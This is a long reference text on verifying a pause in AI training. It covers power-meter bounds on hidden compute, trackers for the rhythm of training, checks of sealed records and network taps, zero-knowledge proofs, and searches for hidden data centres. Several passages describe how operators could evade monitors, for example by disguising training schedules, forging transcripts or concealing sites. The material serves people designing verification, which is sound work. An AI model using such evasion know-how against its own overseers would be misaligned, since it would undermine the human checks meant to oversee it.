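Every operation a chip performs uses energy, so a building that used very little electricity can't have done much computation. But the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on an Nvidia A100, the data-centre chip that preceded the H100. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic needs far more energy than 8-bit. The values the chip multiplied also changed the energy per operation by nearly a factor of two.

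Clock speed also affects how much power a chip draws, and an operator with nothing to hide might lower it to save energy. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, slowed the clocks of H100s during reinforcement learning. In one setup, this cut the chips' energy use per training token (a word or piece of a word) by 28 per cent and their speed by less than 1 per cent.

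A monitor that sees only power therefore can't tell a small amount of computation that uses a lot of energy per operation from a large amount that uses little. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the largest amount of hidden computation that is consistent with a power reading, and call it beta (β).

### Deriving beta

The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work ran. The monitor can't confirm the second assumption from the meter, so it would need another method, such as re-running some of the work. The values below are for an A100 that uses 16-bit numbers for declared work and 8-bit numbers for any hidden work.

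| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| C_max | Operations the chip could perform in the whole period, at peak speed in the declared number format | 312 trillion a second × length of the period |
| h | Share of C_max that the declared work uses | The operator chooses it |
| r_hi, r_lo | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r_cov | Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
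| ΔE₀ | Gap between the highest and lowest possible overhead, the energy the chip uses without computing | 41.2 watts × length of the period |
| γ | Peak speed in the hidden work's number format, divided by peak speed in the declared one | 2 |

The monitor can raise an alarm only if the meter shows more energy than an honest operator could have used. That maximum is the declared work at its highest cost, r_hi × h × C_max, plus the highest possible overhead. Suppose the declared work actually ran at the lowest cost and the overhead was also at its lowest. The operator then has (r_hi − r_lo) × h × C_max + ΔE₀ joules to spend on hidden work before the alarm goes off. Dividing by r_cov turns these joules into operations, and dividing by C_max expresses them as a share of the chip's capacity:

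energy limit = h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov × C_max)

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work occupies at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. In that time the chip can perform at most γ(1 − h) × C_max hidden operations. β is the smaller of the two limits:

β = min[h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov × C_max), γ(1 − h)]

If β is 1, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to the most the chip could have done in the declared format over the whole period. β can exceed 1 because the A100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

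### Results for the A100

More declared work gives more cover for hidden work, which raises the energy limit, but leaves less time for it, which lowers the time limit. β is therefore greatest where the two limits are equal. On the A100 this happens when declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity. The energy limit is then 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 and the time limit is 2 × 0.58, so both are 1.16, the worst case. Above 42 per cent, the time limit is the lower of the two, and the meter reading rules out nothing further.

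The worst case may be too pessimistic, because it assumes the operator has every advantage at once, which a real schedule might not achieve. To test this, Kimpson and colleagues built a schedule that did the same declared work as an honest run with less energy and used the energy saved for hidden operations. It passed the alarm test while hiding work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

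A monitor can lower the upper figure if it can learn or assume more. The conditions in the rows below are cumulative.

| Added condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The monitor has the meter and has checked the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| It re-runs the declared work on its own hardware to measure the energy cost | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two tested versions of a language-model layer | 0.071 |
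| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead never fell to that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Re-running the work lowers β to 0.34 only if the monitor knows the chip's clock speed. Otherwise β stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no method a monitor could use today to establish the clock speed. The last two conditions are assumptions about what a cheater would do, and the monitor can't test them with the meter.

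Even 0.059 leaves room for a lot of training. If the same fraction applied to 10,000 H100s over 90 days, it would allow about 4.6 × 10^24 operations, or 15 per cent of the 90-day run calculated earlier. Nobody has shown that the fraction applies to a whole data centre. The measurements come from the built-in energy counters of single A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for many chips together, where the operator can also choose how to spread the declared work.

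### Full shutdown and partial pause

In a full shutdown, the operator declares no work, so h is zero and only the overhead slack remains in the energy limit. A meter should therefore confirm a full shutdown far better than it can confirm a ban on training while inference continues. This comparison is this reference's deduction from the formula. Kimpson and colleagues did not test a shutdown, although they remark that an idle machine offers "almost no cover".

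The paper's own figures are less reassuring for chips that are idle but still switched on. Dividing the 41.2 watts of slack by 159 watts (0.51 picojoules per operation × 312 trillion operations a second) gives a β of 0.26. That is less than a quarter of 1.16, but a company that secretly used a quarter of its capacity would still be seriously violating the pause.

The 0.51 figure comes from operations on zeros, which compute nothing useful. If the energy use of the language-model layers is assumed instead, β for a shutdown falls to about 0.05. Under the same assumption, β for a partial pause is about 0.40, unless the monitor can also re-run the declared work at a known clock speed. A shutdown has no declared work to re-run, so the 0.05 figure does not depend on that access.

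Switching the chips off removes most of the remaining room for hidden training. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, put the power draw of an H100 generating text at about 600 watts and estimated that servers, networking and cooling roughly double the total. A data centre with 10,000 busy H100s would then draw about 12.5 megawatts. Suppose that after a shutdown the meter shows 200 kilowatts, which the operator says is for lighting, security and basic cooling. If all of that power secretly went to H100s at 600 watts each, it could run about 330 of them. Over 90 days, at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform about 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the run on 10,000 chips.

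That figure is an estimate rather than a strict limit, because running the chips at lower clock speeds would yield more operations per joule. The monitor also has to meter every source of power, including any on-site generators.

During a partial pause, the data centre would draw the same 12.5 megawatts whether its chips were training or serving customers. The monitor would therefore learn very little from the total energy used and would have to look at how the power changes from second to second.

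### The rhythm of training

In large-scale pre-training, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of data, exchange their results, update the weights and start again. They draw about 30 per cent less power while communicating than while computing. The cycle takes roughly a second, and because the chips go through it together, the power draw of the whole building swings. When Meta trained the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, the swings reached tens of megawatts, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inference has no shared cycle, since requests arrive and finish at different times.

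*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter at the building's power input could detect this rhythm. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can change the cycle time of the whole run. In the paper's simulations, a standard test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of steady runs but only 23 per cent of runs with moderate drift.

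They replaced it with a tracker of a kind that researchers also use in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

1. Cut five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping frames, each 16 seconds long.
2. In each frame, measure how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out from the frame's typical level.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump from one frequency to another.
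4. Average the score along that path and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

A training run produces a strong frequency that changes slowly, so a smooth path can follow it and score highly. Inference produces brief, scattered peaks that no smooth path can follow. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run, the tracker detected at least 96 per cent of the runs that operators did not try to hide.

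A moderately fast meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the high and low phases largely cancel out and detection falls to about a third. A utility's billing records are far too coarse to show the rhythm, though they may help to find undeclared sites.

A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so at this rate a compliant data centre would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive recordings and raised an alarm only once enough had built up. This test wrongly flagged three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

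### The cost of hiding the rhythm

An operator who knows about the meter can try to disguise the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight general strategies, and only extreme irregularity in the training schedule hid more than a quarter of the recordings from the tracker. The most effective version hid 73 per cent. But a frontier run lasts for weeks, and the tracker can detect it from only some of the recordings. The combined test flagged 44 per cent of these runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day.

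Of the 200 simulated runs, 26 were still undetected after a day. For 25 of those, the evidence was not growing on average, so a monitor that relied on this test alone could miss them for an entire pause.

Disguising a training run also makes it less efficient. In experiments with a small language model, irregular schedules needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same quality. The most effective disguise needed the least extra compute, 93 per cent, which careful tuning reduced to 81. The version that needed 267 per cent more was easier to detect, and the test flagged every run that used it within six hours.

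If the 93 per cent figure held for large models, a developer who trained secretly throughout a 90-day pause would make about 47 days' worth of normal progress. That would slow the developer considerably without making the cheating pointless. However, the small model had only 30 million weights, and the slowdown could be quite different for frontier models.

### Simulated traces and lawful rhythms

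All these detection rates come from simulated power readings. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements of real hardware. The inference part is the researchers' own model, which they have not checked against measured power, and the false-alarm rate depends on this model. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) generates power traces for inference from real measurements and matches the energy use to within 5 per cent for most of the setups it tested. Running the tracker on traces like these could be a useful improvement, but the decisive test is on a real cluster with an external meter.

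Lawful work can also draw power in a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested three more elaborate detectors on five kinds of load that trained no model, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals, a repetitive program unrelated to AI, and oscillation in a chip's own power controls. Each detector classified at least 97 per cent of the recordings of every load as training. The power-control oscillation is a practical concern because the team had seen something similar on a real A100.

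A monitor could reduce these false alarms by visiting the data centre before the pause and recording the rhythms of its normal equipment. It should also place its meter between the chips and any large battery. Some operators may install batteries to smooth the load for the electricity grid, and these could also flatten the training rhythm. If the pause allows small training jobs, the tracker may detect them but not show their size.

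An alarm therefore confirms only that the power supply showed a regular rhythm. The monitor has to infer that the building was training a model, and support that inference by ruling out lawful causes. The absence of an alarm supports only the inference that no ordinary, synchronised training run took place.

### Sensors inside the server

Instruments closer to the chips separate training from inference more directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power cable of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and took ten million readings a second. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98 per cent using the chips' own counters, but the operator controls the hardware and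 software that report them. Both methods were less accurate against some kinds of disguised training.

The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* learns only what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, and the detector responded to non-AI work as readily as to training.

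This detector can also fail without warning. If the recordings of permitted work include some training, the detector may later miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work. The monitor therefore has to watch the operator make the recordings and then test the detector on work known to be training.

These probes require access to the inside of the servers, which a monitor outside the building doesn't have. The experiments also used one chip at a time, but a site with 10,000 chips might need thousands of probes.

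### Reinforcement learning

All of these methods have trouble with reinforcement learning, because most of it is generating outputs, as in inference. When researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained the larger reasoning version of their Olmo 3 model, generation used 87 per cent of the energy in the post-training specific to that version. Morrison and colleagues describe this work as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". The chips that updated the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for outputs. The imbalance may be smaller in other systems. *DORA* (2026) puts generation at 50 to 80 per cent of the time in each reinforcement learning step.

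The cycle is also much slower than the one the tracker looks for. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation typically takes 15 to 20 minutes per step for a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. If the same chips then update the weights, the one-second rhythm might appear only briefly between long stretches of generation, and many five-minute recordings would not contain it. A monitor could look for the slower alternation instead, but customer demand can also rise and fall over 15 minutes.

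Many developers no longer alternate cleanly between generating outputs and updating the model. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for post-training, one group of chips generates outputs, pausing only to load new weights, while a separate group does the updating. The building then draws power for both activities at once. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system in which the same chips do both, and an update interrupts generation once enough samples are ready. A detector tuned to one of these patterns might miss the other.

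The tracker might still find the group that does the updating. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, it detected runs that accounted for only a fifth of the AI load. But the simulations did not test reinforcement learning. The rest of the load was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs rather than a large volume of generation, and the main run never stopped to wait for outputs.

Some sites may take part in a training run without updating any weights. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) reports that large reinforcement learning jobs increasingly combine chips from several clusters, and the recent systems it describes use separate pools of chips for generating outputs and updating weights. If one building only generates outputs, both the tracker and the detector that recognises permitted work could miss the training run.

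The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that a rule allowing inference might therefore slow reinforcement learning very little. Its author would be confident of a substantial slowdown, given current algorithms, only if monitors did at least one of three things: accounted for more than 95 per cent of the computation or memory use on the declared servers, wiped the servers' memory every few minutes, or re-ran outputs precisely enough that almost no data could be smuggled in them. A power meter can't do the last two, and the A100 results suggest that on its own it would fall far short of accounting for 95 per cent of the computation.

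An outside meter would have been little help in checking the pauses of summer 2026, because other work continued at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A meter could have confirmed a pause only if the companies had moved the affected jobs to named clusters and then shut those clusters down. A future agreement could require this, but the shutdown would also stop any permitted research on the same chips.

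## Checking declared workloads against sealed records

A power meter can't identify the work that a data centre's chips are doing. Records such as model weights, training code and customers' requests could, but they are among the company's most valuable secrets, and it will not give them to a monitor that might pass them to a rival. Researchers have designed a way round this, in which the company first gives the monitor fingerprints of all its records and then, inside a sealed facility, opens a few that the monitor picks.

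The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. Handing over the hash therefore commits the company to the file without revealing it. When the company later reveals the file, the monitor recalculates the hash, and a match shows that the file has not changed since the company handed over the hash. But the log could have been false from the start, so the monitor also has to test whether the records fit what the chips did.

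### Shavit's proposal

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early scheme of this kind for large training runs:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the model weights in the chip's memory and stores a hash of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with its settings, its training data in order and the weights it saved along the way. It gives the monitor hashes of the transcript.
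3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each stored hash, the developer has to supply a transcript that leads to those weights. A small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, restarts training from one set of saved weights and checks whether it arrives close to the next. The cluster reports only whether the test succeeded.

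The moments in the first step have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. They can also be rare, averaging one copy per chip every ten days. At that rate, a company with 100,000 H100s would need about 770 chip inspections a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. A run the size of GPT-3's in 2020, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, uses far fewer chip-days, so the same chance of catching it would take about 24,000 inspections a year. Both figures assume that the run reaches twice the permitted size, because weights saved before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a violation.

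A developer might also forge a transcript, either by claiming that the copied weights were only the random starting values of a new run or by reporting one long run as several short ones. Shavit would require developers to generate the starting weights of every run with a known random-number program, so that the monitor can check them. But other researchers had already fooled the original version of the re-running test, and Shavit left a reliable version as an open problem. Many chips already sold also lack the security features that the logging needs.

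### Recording traffic instead of chip memory

Newer designs put the recorder on the network cables, so they can work with existing chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft by the researcher Naci Cankaya, assumes that rival states will never trust a complex processor the other side could have tampered with. It follows one inference job through the system:

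1. The customer's request enters the cluster and the answer leaves it over optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass cores fused together, sends a copy of the light to a device called a network tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends the monitor only the hashes. Another splitter gives the operator a copy of that signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
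3. The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the monitor picks hashes at random and the operator has to produce the traffic behind them.
5. The traffic goes to a sealed facility inside the data centre, where the operator, the monitor and a third party each have their own computers. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes and re-runs the job with the declared model and settings.
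6. If the computers agree, a short result leaves the facility. It contains little more than a pass or a fail and the hashes concerned.

The monitor must choose its sample after the commitment, or the operator could run the chosen jobs honestly and falsify the rest. *SciCheck* (2026) applies the same rule to training. The trainer divides a run into segments, hashes the saved weights and publishes a combined hash after each pass through the data. The verifier then uses a random number generated after the commitment, such as one from the next block of a blockchain, to select segments and re-runs them.

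Taps matter because the operator doesn't produce their hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a trainer who makes all the commitments could invent a consistent set of records for computation that never happened. With a tap in place, the records also have to match traffic that crossed the cable.

If the pause allows inference, the monitor could also ask the company to commit, before the pause begins, to a hash of every model it will serve. Each re-run would then load weights that match one of those hashes. A matching output would show that a model from before the pause can account for the job, but the company might still be training a new model that it doesn't release.

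### When an honest re-run differs

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. On a busy server, the order often depends on how many requests the chip processes together, so the same model can give slightly different outputs to the same question.

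*DiFR* (2025) argues that a verifier who has to accept several kinds of chip and software will need statistical tests that tolerate small differences between a re-run and the original record. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a re-run can match exactly, even on different hardware, if the operator avoids certain operations whose order can't be reproduced and logs the necessary details, including the software versions, how the model was split across chips and the number of requests in each batch.

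Exact matching is better for a monitor because any tolerance gives a cheater room to hide small changes. However, Cankaya's software demonstrates exact matching only on inference and is not built for speed. Most checks that re-run training still accept a close match. *SciCheck*, for example, measures how far the re-run's final weights are from the committed weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

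*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains that a hash check and a re-run establish different things. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the record, while matching numbers from the re-run show that the recorded computation produces the recorded result. A monitor needs both checks and should report their results separately.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A sealed facility still requires the operator to put secrets in a room with the monitor's computers. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. It is a mathematical certificate that a stated computation gives a stated result, and it reveals nothing else about the private data. The operator could prove that a model with a certain hash produced a certain answer without showing anyone the weights.

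Producing a proof is slow, though checking one takes seconds at most. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the existing systems. For inference, one system takes nearly 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed about 2,000 tokens. The company Attestable reports a much faster system that handles 53 tokens a second on a single H100 for a model with 31 billion weights.

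Training is harder to prove because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the weight update. The review describes a system that proves single steps of a light form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, each step takes two to four minutes to prove, about 1,000 times as long as running it. At four minutes a step, proving every step of a 1,000-step job would take almost three days.

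*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving only how a finished model performs. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove. Although it is called "proof of training", the proof doesn't cover the training steps or show how the trainer obtained the weights. A monitor could use it to learn how capable a model is, but not whether the company trained the model during a pause.

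Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the most ambitious plan, which is to prove the pre-training of frontier models. The trainer would commit to the model's design, data and starting weights, then to intermediate results at every step, while network taps hashed the traffic between servers. An auditor would pick a step and ask for proof of a random sample of its numbers. If at least 1 per cent of the step's numbers were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would have at most about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing them all. A running counter would add up the FLOP, and the trainer could not produce a valid proof once the total passed a declared maximum, so the plan would suit a cap on the size of training runs.

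This plan is still only a design. The three researchers estimate that a working demonstration would take about 36 months and add roughly 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a run like that of Llama 3.1. They list 13 unsolved problems, and they might have to redesign the system if they cannot prove the backward pass at a useful scale. The plan also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several sites, traffic between chips in the same server, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. It therefore could not have checked the pauses of reinforcement learning that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026.

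### One mismatch in thirty

Suppose an operator declares that a cluster of 1,000 H100s ran 1,000 inference jobs in one day. The tap has already sent the hashes. The monitor draws 30 jobs at random from the operator's list. The operator produces all 30 records, and each matches its hash. In the sealed facility, 29 re-runs reproduce the recorded output exactly and one does not.

| Grade | What the monitor may state |
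|---|---|
| Confirmed observation | All 30 records matched their hashes; 29 re-runs reproduced the recorded output and one did not |
| Deduction | With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 150 of the 1,000 jobs would fail the same test, assuming the draw was random and the test works equally well on every job |
| Unverified claim | The operator's explanation of the mismatch, and its statement that the 970 untested jobs ran as declared |
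| Unknown | What caused the mismatch, and whether the cluster also ran jobs that are not on the list |

The deduction allows for many more failures than the one observed because the monitor sampled only 30 of the 1,000 jobs. If the mismatched job were the only one, the monitor would have had a 3 per cent chance of drawing it, so there are probably others.

According to Cankaya's system overview, a re-run can fail because the operator declared false settings, because something went wrong technically, or because the job was not what the operator claimed. The monitor therefore can't report that the operator cheated on that basis alone. How suspicious a mismatch is depends on how often honest jobs fail. If 1 per cent of them fail, a sample of 30 honest jobs has about a 25 per cent chance of containing at least one failure. If one in 10,000 fails, that chance is 0.3 per cent. The monitor needs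 to measure the failure rate for honest jobs in trials before the pause begins.

Suppose the operator explains a mismatch by saying it logged the wrong batch size. The facility can repeat the re-run with the corrected figure, and if the output now matches, the monitor has confirmed that the new settings account for the result. The monitor still doesn't know whether the original error was deliberate. Sampling another hundred jobs would show whether such errors are common, and whether they cluster on one faulty server or at the times when the operator had the most to hide.

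The operator would fail the challenge outright if it could not produce a record or produced one that did not match its hash. If the computers in the facility disagreed with one another, no result would leave the facility and an investigation would start. A malicious computer could cause such faults on purpose to leak information, so the two sides would also have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

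### Chips, sensors and people

Baker and colleagues sort ways of verifying AI agreements into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify a whole agreement on its own. Shavit's logging belongs to the chip layer and Cankaya's design to the network layer. The sensor layer combines the power measurements described earlier with re-running workloads on a small trusted cluster.

| Layer | What the monitor relies on | What exists |
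|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's maker, design and built-in software | Several makers have built or announced versions, but attackers can probably break them |
| Network taps | The taps, the cabling and the sealed facility | Prototype taps; no complete system |
| Power meters and similar sensors, with re-running | The sensors and a trusted cluster | Simulations and tests on single chips |
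| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who know of a violation and will report it | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Employees who are honest or lie badly | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Each state's own agencies and sources | In use, but other states can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* lists two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, that built prototype taps in 2025 and 2026. But the full device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which also removes hidden signals from the traffic, still needs testing on real equipment. Its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

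The first working system will probably check only inference, which is where Cankaya recommends starting in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. An inference job can run on a few hundred chips with modest external traffic, but a training run may fill the whole cluster, with far heavier traffic between its chips. A monitor starting now would depend mainly on human inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits.

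The taps would need inspectors too. If the operator ran an extra cable out of the building, the tap's record would be incomplete, and the monitor could not tell from the hashes. Guards, cameras and wiring checks would have to protect the equipment for as long as the pause lasts.

### Declared work and undeclared work

If all 30 re-runs had matched, or even all 1,000, the monitor could say that the declared jobs ran as declared, but not that the cluster did nothing else. The monitor drew its sample from the operator's list, so it could not have selected a job missing from that list, however large the sample.

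The monitor can partly solve this by sampling from a list that the operator doesn't write. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors pick chips, and any chip may hold a hash from an undeclared run for which the developer has no acceptable transcript. With taps, the monitor can pick from all the recorded traffic, and the operator has to explain the traffic behind the chosen hash, so an unlisted job could be detected if it sent anything over the cable. A training run that stays inside the cluster sends nothing until someone moves the finished model, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* aims to stop the results from leaving unnoticed, not to prevent the hidden work.

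To find work that stays inside, the monitor has to look for unexplained chip-hours, which evaluators inside a company could also do. The operator could hide work from this check by declaring that its jobs ran more slowly than they did. Baker and colleagues therefore list it as an open problem to estimate how fast a cluster could have done the declared work. A power meter gives a separate upper limit on hidden computation, but the limit is loose when the chips are busy.

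The monitor could also try to leave no memory for a hidden run by filling the servers' memory with random data. It would then ask for randomly chosen pieces under a strict time limit, which a server could meet only if it had stored the data there. This would erase any weights from a hidden run, unless the operator had saved a copy elsewhere. Cankaya's system overview estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for the drives in their servers. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* called for wiping memory every few minutes, which would be impossible at that speed.

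None of these checks can rule out training in secret data centres, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes.

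## Searching for undeclared data centres

A monitor also has to look for undeclared data centres. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory estimate how small a data centre must be to escape detection.

### Three sub-problems

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide this task into three sub-problems.

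| Sub-problem | Solved when | Last resort |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape from the control regime | No monitored data centre breaks the agreement | Cut the power to the building |
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | Every new chip above the limit goes to a monitored data centre | Halt chip production |
| Detecting hidden capacity | No data centre above the limit is unknown | None |

Lowering the compute limit makes monitored sites and new chips more expensive to control, but control is still possible because the monitor knows these chips exist and can track each one. New chips also come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

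The search for undeclared data centres fails first for smaller ones, because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are far more of those to check. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the monitor would need to search only once, when the agreement began.

This ranking describes which task gets harder fastest as sites shrink. The other two may still be unsolved. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that controls at monitored sites will work, partly because the monitor can always cut the power.

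### Cooling equipment

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it often stands outdoors or on the roof. Koopmanschap and Barten compare cooling at sites of three different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How common it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
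| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Small air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 m² of floor space, and a row of cooling towers is unusual on a building that small. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks much like a supermarket's.

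Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier, which judges whether a satellite image shows a data centre, recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence about small sites in general, since a classifier that recognised half of such sites would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time.

Some large sites also lack the usual signs. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres from public sources, notes in its *Methodology* that Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. It expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. The group also looks for backup generators and electrical substations, which help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

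Satellites detect cooling equipment, not chips, so the detection limit is better expressed as 10 MW than as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis has nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, while a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has fewer than 500, according to its *Huawei Horinger*. As chips become more efficient, developers will be able to fit more compute into a building too small to recognise.

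### Finding a site from scratch

Recognising a data centre in a photograph is much easier than finding one in a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres without prior leads.

Epoch AI's searches usually begin with a written lead. After a New York Times report mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, researchers looked through images of Madison County, found freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to a known Amazon site in Indiana. Without a lead, a monitor would have to check every plausible building. If a country had a million of them and a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out about 1,000 buildings that weren't data centres.

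Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that Epoch AI had located 44 per cent of global AI compute, at 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten report an older figure, now out of date, that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

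These shares are not detection probabilities, because Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites and does not try to find every building. Many of the remaining chips may therefore be in ordinary data centres it has not yet examined. It acknowledges that sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

### Deliberate concealment

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most data centres with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

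They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of open sources. The analysis is evidence that outsiders can find sites of that size, but it doesn't show that smaller ones are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may have better methods, and the effect of active concealment is very uncertain.

Electricity records could reveal data centres that satellite images miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. An electricity company would notice such a load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power day and night. An operator could also avoid the company's records by generating its own power. Some naval reactors produce enough electricity for a site of this size.

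On-site generators may be visible from above. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

Combining two methods helps most when the same disguise doesn't defeat both. Suppose satellite images would reveal half of all hidden sites of a certain size, and electricity records would reveal 40 per cent. Together they would reveal 70 per cent if the two methods are independent. But an underground site with its own generator might escape both, so a monitor that expects deliberate concealment can't assume independence.

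### How long a hidden site would need

Whether a hidden site matters depends on how quickly it could complete a forbidden run. At 40 per cent of peak speed, as in the earlier examples, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second. The time a run takes is its total FLOP divided by that speed. The table also shows sites with 1,000 and 100,000 H100s.

| Size of run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
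|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

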